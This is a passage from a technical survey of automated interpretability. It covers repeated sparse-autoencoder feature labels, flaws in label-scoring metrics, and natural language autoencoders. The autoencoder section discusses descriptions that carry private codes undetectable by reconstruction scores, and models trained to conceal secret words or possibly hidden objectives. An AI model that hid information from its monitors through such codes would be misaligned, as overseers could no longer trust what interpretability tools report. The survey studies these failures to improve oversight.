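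An explainer given only activating text would presumably label one of these features "definite articles" and the other "possessives". Both labels would be accurate, but neither would show that the features have much the same effect. Conversely, two features might fire on the same plural nouns while one promotes "are" and the other does something else. An explainer would label both "plural nouns" based on their activating text, but a reader interested in what the model does with plurals would need a separate label for each.

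Zhang and Wang call the first pattern feature sharding and explain why training allows it. If two features fired on the same inputs, the SAE could merge them and reduce its sparsity penalty. Features that write the same direction in different contexts incur no extra penalty for staying separate, so they can persist. Zhang and Wang found that in 21.5% of pairs with closely aligned directions, the two features fired in largely separate places. In another 15.3%, one feature fired almost only where the other did, which is compatible with absorption.

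Their survey of more than 600 SAEs suggests that this redundancy is greatest among the features with the largest average share of the total activation. In the median SAE, the top quarter of features by this measure had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (features with a decoder similarity above 0.7) as the average feature. Features with more similar directions also tended to have machine-written labels with more similar meanings, with a rank correlation of 0.42, so some of the repetition in labels probably reflects repetition in the features.

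Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport to compare whole dictionaries, but they don't give every feature equal mass. Each feature's mass is its share of the total squared activation, so a feature has more mass if it fires often and strongly. The penalty for matching two features depends on how dissimilar they are, and the Sinkhorn algorithm finds the transport plan.

Suppose one SAE has a feature for numbers, and another SAE splits it into a feature for dates and a feature for all other numbers. The dates feature has 25% of the original's squared activation and the other has 75%, so their activation similarities to the original are √0.25 = 0.50 and √0.75 = 0.87. A rule that only matched features with a similarity above 0.7 would miss the dates feature. The transport plan sends 25% of the original's mass to the dates feature and 75% to the other, exactly matching the split. In a simple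 model of absorption, if a dates feature absorbs 20% of the numbers feature's squared activation, the plan sends 20% of the numbers feature's mass to it. These results hold when these features are matched only with each other, but in a full dictionary, all features compete for the same mass.

Suvorikova and colleagues do not study similarity between labels. Applying their measures to the "plural nouns" features at a single site would help show which of those features do the same thing.

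### What is known about machine-written labels

McCann expects labels from automated pipelines to repeat at least as often as the human ones, because explainers see fewer examples and also write short descriptions. But McCann didn't measure this, and no one appears to have published a repetition rate for a whole dictionary of machine-written labels, whether on Neuronpedia, for Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind's public SAEs for Gemma 2), or from Delphi (EleutherAI's labeling software).

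A great deal of repetition can go unnoticed in a small sample of labels. If every label in a dictionary of 16,384 features covered exactly six features, a random sample of 100 features would contain only one or two pairs with the same label.

Exact matching also works poorly for machine-written labels, because explainers rarely use the same words twice. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini labels one feature in layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B "the plural form of nouns" and one in layer 5 "variations and plural forms of nouns". McCann's method would count these as two labels, though a human annotator might well have written "plural nouns" for both. Even a single feature in layer 20 has two labels, "plural nouns, particularly in a possessive form" from GPT-4o mini and "ending in 's'" from a Gemini model. A fair count would have to group labels by meaning, and the result would depend on how similar two labels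 must be to count as the same.

The labeling instructions also affect how often labels repeat. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 labeled features of a system that recommends products. The prompt called for a broad label, such as "Jewelry", but when a label resembled an earlier one, Claude added a more specific subtype. This design would keep repetition low whether or not the added detail was correct.

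A direct comparison should be possible, since Marks and colleagues used the same Gemma SAEs that Neuronpedia displays. Someone could collect the machine-written labels for the features that the researchers labeled by hand, group both sets of labels by meaning, and compare them. Both sets would then describe the same features.

Kim and colleagues come closer to measuring whether machine-written labels miss details, though they didn't count repeated labels. They gave each feature labels from three explainers, and their experts looked for patterns in the activating text that all three labels had missed, such as a shared topic or a common word ending. By the three experts' classifications, the labels missed a pattern for 5%, 9% and 9% of the features, so a more specific true label was probably available for those. By the same classifications, another 43–46% had no coherent pattern. A vague label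 on such a feature isn't label collapse, because there is no more specific label to find. These percentages are rough, since the classifier that extended the experts' judgments was often wrong, and only 27 of the 233 separately checked features had labels that missed a pattern.

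## Why a repeated label can still score well

A label that doesn't distinguish between features often scores well, because the scorer usually only has to tell a feature's activating text from text picked at random, and a broad label is enough for that. Researchers use scores to filter out bad labels, so the filter often misses labels like this.

### How the scores work

Paulo and colleagues compare six scores. Simulation comes from OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-2, and they introduced the other five.

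- In simulation, the scorer reads the label and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.
- In detection, the scorer reads whole snippets, five at a time, and decides which ones activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, every snippet has some marked tokens. In some snippets these are the tokens that activate the feature, and in others they are different tokens. The scorer decides which snippets have the right marks.
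- For the embedding score, a small model turns the label and the snippets into vectors. The score is the chance that an activating snippet is closer to the label than a non-activating one is.
- The surprisal score measures how much the label helps a language model predict a snippet. A good label helps more with activating snippets than with others.
- For the intervention score, the researchers strengthen the feature while the model writes, then measure how much easier the resulting text makes it to guess the label.

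For four of the scores, the table shows the cost and the rank correlation with human ratings of 81 labels.

| Score | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 or more | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

The human raters compared each label with snippets for one feature, so they could not notice that other features fit the label equally well.

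A vague label can score much higher on fuzzing than on detection. One feature in Gemma 2 9B activates on "is" in phrases such as "This is needed because Magento". Its label described verbs that connect a subject to further details, often in formal or descriptive writing, and scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. With this label, the scorer could recognise the marked verb, but it also accepted ordinary sentences that don't activate the feature.

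### Why random text is too easy

Suppose one feature fires on plural nouns in algebra texts, such as "polynomials", and another on plural nouns in news reports, such as "senators". An explainer labels both "plural nouns". If the scorer applies this label perfectly, it accepts every activating snippet, and its only mistakes are the non-activating snippets that also fit the label. With equal numbers of each kind,

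accuracy = 1 − r/2

where r is the share of non-activating snippets that fit the label. The table assumes that one word in twenty is a plural noun and that a snippet has 24 words.

| Non-activating snippets for the algebra feature | Share that fits "plural nouns" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random text with a random word marked (fuzzing) | 5% | 97.5% |
| Random text without marks (detection) | 71% | 65% |
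| News text with a plural noun marked | 100% | 50% |

The label "plural nouns" scores well in fuzzing for both features, but a scorer using it to tell the two features apart does no better than chance. The label "plural nouns in algebra" would score close to 100% on all three tests, but its fuzzing score would be only 2.5 points higher than that of "plural nouns".

Detection gives "plural nouns" a lower score, but only because most snippets contain a plural noun. A label for something rarer can be far too broad and still score well. If a feature fires on 0.1% of all snippets and its label fits 2%, only one in twenty of the snippets that fit the label activates the feature, yet detection accuracy is about 98%.

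Paulo and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest taking counterexamples from features with similar directions. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels couldn't distinguish such features.

The marks in fuzzing can also reveal the answer if their positions differ between activating and non-activating snippets. Chen removed this clue by giving the non-activating snippets the same mark positions as the activating ones. The features ranked in much the same order as before, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.87 for two scoring models. The text of the snippets didn't change, so the test isn't much harder for a broad label.

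Yes-or-no tests also don't measure how strongly a feature fires. Zhang and Wang created 80 artificial features, each with a correct explanation and one that reversed which of two scenes activated the feature more strongly. Detection and fuzzing were much worse than Zhang and Wang's own scoring rule at distinguishing the correct explanation from the reversed one.

### What McCann's proposition proves

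McCann offers a proof that detection scores do not depend on whether features share a label. If two features have the same label and fire on exactly the same texts in the test set, any score that depends only on the label and on where the feature fires must be the same for both.

The proposition proves very little. If two features fire on exactly the same test texts, no description of when they fire could separate them on that test, and the shared label may well be right. It doesn't apply to the algebra and news features, which never fire on the same text. McCann calls the assumption of identical firing strong and argues that features with the same label will at least tend to fire together. The algebra and news features don't, and "plural nouns" still scores well for both because the random snippets are easy to reject.

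Repeating a label across features doesn't affect its detection scores, because the scorer handles one feature at a time. But a detection test can still penalise a broad label if the non-activating snippets are well chosen, as in the last row of the table.

### Comparing a feature with its neighbours

McCann proposes two remedies but ran neither on machine-written labels. The first, discrimination scoring, compares a feature f with the k features that activate on the most similar sets of texts. For each neighbour g, a judge reads f's label and two texts, one that activates only f and one that activates only g. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks f's text as more likely to activate the labelled feature.

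If f and g have the same label, they can't both score well on this comparison. The judge gets the same label whichever feature is being scored, so choosing f's text counts as correct for f and wrong for g. Their scores therefore add up to 1, apart from ties. If the judge rates "polynomials" a more typical plural noun than "senators", the algebra feature might score 0.7, and the news feature would then score 0.3.

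However, McCann's way of choosing neighbours would miss this pair. It uses Jaccard similarity, the number of texts on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does, and this is zero for the algebra and news features. The algebra feature's neighbours would be other features that fire on algebra texts, and the label "plural nouns" might distinguish it from those quite well. The method would tend to select near-duplicates, for which a shared label is most likely to be correct. Choosing neighbours with similar labels or similar directions would include more pairs like the algebra and news features. McCann expects different ways of choosing neighbours to rank labels in a similar order, but hasn't tested this.

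Compute may be less of an obstacle than McCann suggests. McCann estimates that using eight neighbours, with four pairs for each, takes about 32 times as much compute as a single detection score. But those 32 pairs contain only 64 texts to judge, and Paulo and colleagues use 200 snippets to score each feature.

### Dividing by the number of features

The other remedy takes less compute and divides a label's detection score by the number of features that have the label. If "plural nouns" scores 0.95 for one of the 101 features that share it in McCann's data, the adjusted score is 0.95/101, or about 0.009.

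Dividing a label's score by the number of features that share it penalises correct labels as heavily as vague ones. If two features do the same thing and share an accurate label that scores 0.95, each gets an adjusted score of 0.475. A nonsense label that no other feature has would score about 0.5 by chance, and the adjustment wouldn't lower it. An explainer trained to maximise the adjusted score would therefore score higher by replacing a correct shared label with unique nonsense.

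Rewording a label also easily avoids the penalty. If one of the two features is relabeled "nouns in the plural", both scores return to 0.95 although the labels are no more informative. Machine-written labels already vary like this without any incentive, so the penalty would miss much of their repetition. Grouping labels by meaning would help with rewording, but the penalty would still lower the scores of correct labels that features share. The adjusted score also depends on how many features the researchers label, because a larger sample will usually contain more features with the same label.

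### Testing against close alternatives

Harder counterexamples make a score more informative without penalising repeated labels. Hoang and colleagues, for example, compared NFL merchandise with tennis merchandise. A neuron that responded to sports merchandise in general would have fired more strongly on the NFL images only about half the time, so their near-perfect result shows that the label "nfl team merchandise" wasn't too narrow.

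In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) proposed a related test for language models, using counterexamples that are similar in meaning to the activating text. According to McCann, they found that detection scores are biased towards recall, meaning that a label gets credit for covering all the activating text and loses little for also covering other text.

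Which labels a counterexample can show to be too broad depends on how it resembles the activating text. The texts closest in meaning to an algebra snippet are probably other algebra texts. They would show that the label "algebra" is too broad, but the scorer could still use "plural nouns" to reject the ones with no plural noun marked. Showing that "plural nouns" is too broad requires examples of plural nouns from other subjects. A good test would therefore need several sets of counterexamples, each similar to the activating text in a different way.

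Another way to test a label is to write new text from it and check whether the feature fires. In one example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia's label described instructions for web development, and texts written from it didn't activate the feature at all. Texts written from a more specific label, which named the Dart programming language and objects such as "package:flutter", activated it strongly. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but fired on the word "Hates" in film titles. This label was also too broad, since "Hates" is only one such verb, and texts written from it failed to activate the feature.

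### High scores from random networks

Even features of an untrained network can score well. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B then labeled and scored 100 features from each SAE. As a control, the researchers fed the trained models a new random vector for every token, so no word had a consistent representation.

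In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The paper also lists randomly chosen features with their scores. The table covers the ten features from layers 0 to 16 for three versions of this model. The random version shown kept its trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input), but all its other weights were random.

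| Version | Average score | Features above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 6 of 10 |
| Random | 0.83 | 5 of 10 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0 of 10 |

Ten features are too few to measure the gap, but they show how random networks get high scores. A random network still gives the same word a similar representation each time it occurs, so an SAE can find features for single words. One feature from the random version, which fires on "record", scored 0.97.

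Some of the high-scoring labels are poor. A label about body parts and objects held in the hand scored 0.92 for a feature that fires on "hand", although three of the feature's five printed examples are the phrase "on the other hand". Another feature's label was about the token "ol" at the ends of words, but its examples were words such as "undaunted", "vaunted" and "haunted". This label scored 0.93, perhaps because the scorer could use the hint about word endings.

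Heap and colleagues found that trained and random networks differ in the entropy of the tokens that activate a feature, which is low if the feature fires on only one or a few tokens. This entropy rises from layer to layer in trained models, as features become more abstract, but not in random models. Label information might not reveal the difference, because features for the tokens "record", "hand" and "spectrum" would get different labels.

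Other comparisons suggest that the overlap depends on the model and on which weights are random. Heap and colleagues found lower scores for the random versions of small models. *SAEBench* (2025) found only slightly higher scores for a trained Pythia 1B than for a random one, but the trained model's SAEs did much better on most tests with human-supplied answers. Paulo and colleagues paired a trained model with a random-weight SAE, whose median detection score was 0.54, compared with 0.74 to 0.76 for trained SAEs.

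In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also used a trained model, but fixed or restricted parts of the SAE. They labeled 200 features from each SAE for Gemma 2 2B and tested each label on 50 activating and 50 random sequences. In the abstract, they report an average accuracy of 0.87 for the restricted SAEs and 0.90 for normal ones, from a single run.

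That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the restricted SAE that nearly matched the normal one could still learn a lot. Each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, but a direction within this limit can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to almost any target, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The SAE was also free to learn when each feature should fire, which is what the labels describe. When Korznikov and colleagues set the weights that determine firing to random values and froze them, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Scores therefore depend on learned firing patterns, though they are a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right directions.

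### When three explainers agree

Kim and colleagues' DECODE system adds human judgment to the scores. It follows earlier work such as FADE, a 2025 framework by Puri, Jain and colleagues that uses four measures to distinguish bad labels from defective features. DECODE covers 16,384 features in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature has 20 activating examples and three labels, written by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each label has a fuzzing, a detection and an embedding score, so each feature has nine scores.

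An expert works through three stages. The first compares pairs of features with similar directions and looks for arbitrary splits. The second checks whether the labels match the activating examples. If they don't, the expert decides in the third stage whether the labels missed a pattern or there was no pattern to find. At each stage, a classifier extends the expert's decisions to the remaining features. Three experts produced these results:

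| Diagnosis | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| No coherent pattern | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Labels missed a shared context | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Labels missed a surface pattern, such as a word ending | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Arbitrary split | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The classifier made nearly all of the decisions behind the experts' apparent close agreement on the two largest categories. Among the features that experts diagnosed themselves, only 18–24% had no coherent pattern. Those features weren't a random sample, so this lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate.

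Kim and colleagues checked the diagnoses against reference answers that one author prepared for 233 features with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They used macro-F1, which gives each category equal weight and is 1 for perfect agreement. The experts' decisions scored 0.60–0.65, and the classifier's scored 0.23–0.29.

Scores alone did badly at identifying features with no coherent pattern. A rule based only on DECODE's default thresholds classified 58% of these features as well explained and correctly identified 10%, compared with 67–87% in the experts' results. But the rule accepted labels with an average score above 0.35, even though guessing gives 0.5, so a stricter threshold might have identified more of these features.

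DECODE also treats agreement among the three explainers as a sign of reliability. It splits each label into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each label has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases. A group's score is the total weight of its phrases, multiplied by 1 if all three explainers contributed to it, by ½ if two did and by 0 if only one did. The consensus score is the sum of the group scores divided by 3.

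Applied to the feature for plural nouns in algebra, this formula can favour shared vagueness:

| What the three explainers write | Consensus |
|---|---|
| All write "plural nouns" | 1.00 |
| One adds "in algebra" | 0.83 |
| Two add "in algebra" | 0.83 |
| Each adds a different detail | 0.50 |
| All add "in algebra" | 1.00 |

If only one explainer notices the algebra, its better label lowers the consensus. Three equally vague labels get a perfect score.

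Kim and colleagues acknowledge that explainers may share biases, and use the nine scores as a second check. But these scores rely on random non-activating text or random marks, so they are unlikely to show that a label is too broad. Llama is also the scorer as well as one of the explainers.

The experts provide better protection, because they can look for a pattern in the examples before reading the labels. Two of them did this consistently, but the third read the groups of similar phrases first and later reversed three decisions, which Kim and colleagues attribute to anchoring on the explainers' wording. The two "missed" categories in the experts' results are cases of shared vagueness. Their frequency is uncertain, because Expert 2's results include 17 times as many missed surface patterns as Expert 1's.

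Llama wrote its labels from activating examples alone, which don't directly show where a feature stops firing. A stronger test of agreement would check whether a scorer can use the wording shared by all three explainers to tell the feature from others with similar labels.

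## Natural language autoencoders and descriptions that must reconstruct

The scores in the previous section apply to a label after an explainer has written it, and vague labels often pass. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) builds a different test into training. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model must rebuild the activation from those words alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026).

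An NLA describes activations instead of labeling neurons or SAE features. An activation here is the whole vector that a language model computes at one layer for one token, so every token of a text can have its own description.

### How the training works

The model under study, called the target, stays fixed. The other two models start as copies of it.

1. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
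2. The reconstructor reads the paragraphs and outputs a vector.
3. Training compares this vector with the original activation.

For an activation h, a description z and a reconstruction AR(z), the loss is the average squared distance

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The reconstruction error can't be backpropagated through text to the verbalizer, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to smaller errors more likely.

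Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. An FVE of 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads texts cut off at random points and summarizes what a language model would be thinking about at each cut. The verbalizer then learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. The warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

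### Why one description for everything scores zero

Suppose the verbalizer writes the same description for every activation. The reconstructor then has the same input every time and can only output one vector, a. Its loss is

average of ‖h − a‖² = average of ‖h − h̄‖² + ‖h̄ − a‖²

The best choice is a = h̄. Its loss equals the denominator of the FVE, so the score is 0. Total collapse therefore gets the worst score of any description scheme with a well-trained reconstructor, and no rule about equal use is needed to prevent it.

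When there is more than one description, the best reconstruction from each description is the mean of the activations that share it. The loss is then the k-means error from DeepCluster, with descriptions in place of cluster numbers. The table uses four activations, each a single number: 0, 2, 10 and 12.

| Descriptions | Best reconstructions | Average squared error | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all four | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 26 | 0 |
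| One for each pair | 1, 1, 11, 11 | 1 | 0.96 |
| One for each activation | 0, 2, 10, 12 | 0 | 1 |

Partial collapse worsens reconstruction much less. If 0 and 2 came from letters and digits in base64 text, describing both as "base64" would worsen reconstruction by at most 0.04. The objective rewards distinctions that change the activation a lot or occur often, but a reader may care about others.

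Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested what happens to text that never varies. They added a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed to every warm-start summary, and the verbalizer learned to end every description with it. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within the first 100 of about 780 iterations. The researchers explain that, because descriptions are limited to 150 tokens, a constant sentence takes up space that informative words could use, without helping reconstruction. Without a limit, the sentence would presumably not have made reconstruction worse.

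The protection also depends on keeping the target model fixed. In clustering, a network that trains its own representations can make them all alike. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a similar result from training the target to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions. At every strength tested, this training removed facts that a simple classifier had been able to read from the activations, while the model predicted text as well as before. Dingeto's alternative uses correct answers from outside the model to train the target to keep chosen facts readable. New NLAs' descriptions then gave nearly all of those facts correctly in artificial texts, but only 44–46% in a small pretrained model.

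### What a good reconstruction can hide

The loss doesn't require descriptions to be readable or true. If the verbalizer swapped the words "rabbit" and "mouse" and the reconstructor swapped them back, every reconstruction would stay the same, but readers would be misled. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves more generally that any consistent exchange of texts that the reconstructor undoes leaves every reconstruction score unchanged. A reconstruction score therefore can't guarantee that a person will understand the descriptions correctly.

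The warm start and a KL penalty both discourage private codes. The warm start begins training with ordinary English, and the penalty grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. In early runs without a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some descriptions turn into garbled text even as the FVE rose. After training with both measures, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning carried most of the information.

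Codes can be harder to spot than garbled text. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose facts were all known. In all five standard runs, the pair came to rely on some false statements. When a separately trained reconstructor read the same descriptions, the share of these statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. Denamganaï made a similar swap with two released NLAs and found signs of a private convention in the Gemma NLA but not in the Qwen one.

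Copying the context is another shortcut, since the text before a token largely determines the activation. Descriptions from Anthropic's NLAs sometimes quote the context, but at under 500 tokens they are too short to reproduce the long contexts used in training. Even a short quotation can help reconstruction considerably, though. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They also built an NLA that receives activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions shared runs of 11.2 tokens with the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. The KL penalty discourages copying only to the extent that the warm-start summaries avoided quoting.

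Invented details are the most common problem. For example, a description of a passage on Korean history may name a king who isn't in it. For Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA, Zhang and Turner cite accuracy rates of 64% for claims about a text's theme, 28% for claims about names and other entities, and 24% for finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

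Other tests give conflicting results on how much the details matter. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time in descriptions from a released Qwen NLA, and only about 2% of 1,517 changes clearly affected the reconstruction. Dingeto calls this a lower bound because the test misses some real effects. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, found that replacing names, numbers and quotations lowered the FVE by 0.219, while replacing topics and styles lowered it by only 0.072. About 90% of the original specifics were false.

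Both results can be right, because the post replaced all the specifics at once. In its example, Bing Maps became Stripe and Redmond became Austin, which also changed the subject from maps to payments. A wrong name can still convey the right subject. For example, the name of the wrong Korean king still indicates to the reconstructor that the text is about Korean history.

Finally, the warm start teaches the style of Claude's summaries, which are short paragraphs with headings, and this style persists through the rest of training. The prompt also requires the last point to describe the end of the text, and published descriptions typically close with a paragraph about the final token. The KL penalty helps preserve the style because it discourages changes in wording, whether or not they would help a reader.

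The warm start also affects whether the descriptions are true. Zhang and Turner had Claude write false summaries for one Qwen2.5-7B NLA and ordinary summaries for another.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after training | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

"Plausible" here means true of the text. Even with ordinary summaries, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Claude still usually quoted the final word correctly in the false summaries, which may be enough to earn much of the score. An NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the last token reached 0.67.

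### When reconstruction improves and usefulness doesn't

Bazzani and Mossing tracked what NLAs for Qwen3-8B revealed over 500 training iterations, averaging results over 12 runs. Scores on every test improved greatly in the first 100 iterations. After that, some kept improving, others levelled off, and two declined even though reconstruction was still getting better.

One of the two tests used maths problems. Qwen had to answer immediately with only a number, so any working had to happen internally. The NLA described the activation just before the answer, and a judge checked whether the description mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula. The other test used book excerpts from 1700 to 1920, and a judge estimated the period from the descriptions.

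Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations contained the information, but it helped reconstruction too little, so training replaced it in the descriptions with information that helped more. As in the example with four numbers, a clue to a book's period might change the activation only slightly, and using the same words to describe something else could reduce the error more.

Longer training did help on other tests. In one, Qwen had learned to hide a secret word, and the descriptions revealed the word more often as training went on. So we can't tell from a rising FVE whether a particular kind of information is becoming easier or harder to find.

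### A reward for truth that made descriptions vague

One way to reduce invented details is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing first penalised false claims throughout training, and the descriptions became "vague and hedgy". False claims became rarer, apparently because the verbalizer made fewer specific claims, not because it had more correct information.

One text announces a university event for students of Korean, with Cornell gift cards for the winner. The standard NLA wrongly placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA with the truth reward described it as an academic event or presentation "involving Korean language or cultural participation", in a "likely university setting". For a list of musical genres, the standard NLA's description included a made-up blog in Washington DC, while the truth-reward NLA's description was "Music listing involving release or artist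 context".

A reward for truth favours leaving out details. Suppose a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses 1. At the accuracy rates for Anthropic's NLA, a claim about the theme earns 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 points on average, while a claim about a detail loses 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52. Including a detail would be worthwhile only if a correct one earned more than three times as many points as a false one lost.

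The safest description is one that is always true, such as Denamganaï's example, "the model is processing text". Denamganaï measures how informative a description is by −log μ, where μ is the share of activations it is true of. In base 2, a description true of every activation has 0 bits and one true of one activation in a thousand has about 10, but a reward for truth alone doesn't distinguish between them.

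This is the closest any of these systems comes to label collapse through training. The reward moves descriptions towards phrases that fit many texts, although a more specific description, such as one mentioning an event to recognise students of Korean, would also be true. The reconstruction reward was still active but evidently didn't prevent the drift. Bazzani and Mossing rated vagueness but didn't count how often descriptions repeated, so the size of any collapse is unknown.

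The final method adds the truth reward only for the last 50 iterations. Claude Opus 4.8 compares each description with the preceding text and four possible continuations, then scores it from 1 to 9, with instructions to give almost no credit for statements that are true but empty. The truth reward accounts for about half of the variation in the total reward. Accuracy improved substantially, and the vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6, but the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

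The LessWrong post adds a reward for specifics, equal to the share of names and numbers in a description that also occur in the source text. Over 800 steps this share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while the FVE only went from 0.413 to 0.419, so reconstruction was about as good with correct names as it had been with false ones. But a verbalizer could also raise the share by copying names from the text or by mentioning fewer names, so this reward doesn't rule out vague descriptions either.

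### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that even a perfect reconstruction score would leave the most important part of a description untested. In their example, the first part of a description lists apologetic words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry", and the second attributes the activation to a decision by the model to break bad news gently. The first part identifies the activation and the second explains what it does, but the reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first alone. If the second part instead said that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector, whether or not the claim was true.

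Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the public announcement of the method, defines a good explanation as one that produces an accurate reconstruction. The technical paper is more careful, and recommends reading descriptions for themes and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are missing where they matter most, such as when a model may be hiding an objective and nobody knows the truth from another source.

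The best answer to them comes from experiments that edit a description and test whether the model's behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt stating that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the desired answer, so it didn't work simply by making a word more likely. The description had implied a prediction about the model's behaviour that the experiment could have contradicted.

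Šekrst and Geld accept the result but draw a weaker conclusion from it. In their view, the added vector may work like a new instruction, so the experiment shows that the activation influences the choice, but not that the activation is a belief about rewards. They would use the same procedure as a routine check. If editing an explanatory clause doesn't change the reconstruction, the clause counts as unverified. If it does, researchers can test the clause by steering the model. So the disagreement is mostly about what the reconstruction score shows without such a test.

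Descriptions contain information that a reader couldn't get from the prompt. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied twelve models, each fine-tuned to conceal one of three words. All the models read the same prompt text, which contained none of the words. The descriptions included the word their model was concealing at 12–25% of token positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Bazzani and Mossing also found that Qwen usually guessed a writer's age group, native language or historical period more accurately from the descriptions than from the text itself.

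But identifying what an activation contains is easier than getting the details right. Denamganaï gave a judge an NLA's description of a conversation and a list of short accounts, only one of which was written for that conversation. When the other accounts came from different conversations, the judge ranked the right one above 86% of them. When they were copies of the right one with one or two claims altered, the judge ranked it above 62% of them, compared with 56% when the judge had a description of the wrong conversation. A judge that read the conversation itself scored 99.9%.

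NLA descriptions did even worse at identifying causes. In another of Denamganaï's tests, a hint in the prompt sometimes changed the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A simple classifier could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them learned little about its effect.

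## Forcing labels to be used evenly

Some labeling pipelines choose each label from a fixed list, so they could use the balance constraint from clustering directly. Features would replace images, labels would replace clusters, and the pipeline would have to assign the same number of features to every label.

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) describes a pipeline of this kind. It trains an SAE on CLIP's image representations and compares each feature's direction with CLIP's vectors for a large set of English words. Each feature gets the closest word, and any number of features can get the same word. A balance constraint would be easy to add, but no published study appears to have balanced automated feature labels and measured whether they became more accurate. The best evidence comes from related tasks with known answers.

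### Photographs that match too many captions

The closest of these tasks is image search. A model such as CLIP turns a caption and a collection of photographs into vectors, and the search returns the photograph whose vector is most similar to the caption's. The search tends to return a few photographs for far too many captions and others almost never. This problem, called hubness, arises partly because networks pack their vectors into a narrow region, where a photograph near the middle is close to many captions. A word near the middle of CLIP's vocabulary could likewise be the closest word to many unrelated features.

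Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, treat hubness as a failure of balance. Suppose photograph A is a hub and the similarities are:

| | Photograph A | Photograph B | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 | B |
| Caption 2 | 0.32 | 0.20 | A |

Both captions retrieve A. Subtracting 0.05 from every similarity to A corrects caption 1 and leaves caption 2 unchanged.

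Sinkhorn Normalization finds such adjustments for a whole collection. It requires every caption to send out the same total and every photograph to receive the same total, and runs ten rounds of the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm. Each entry of the resulting table has the form

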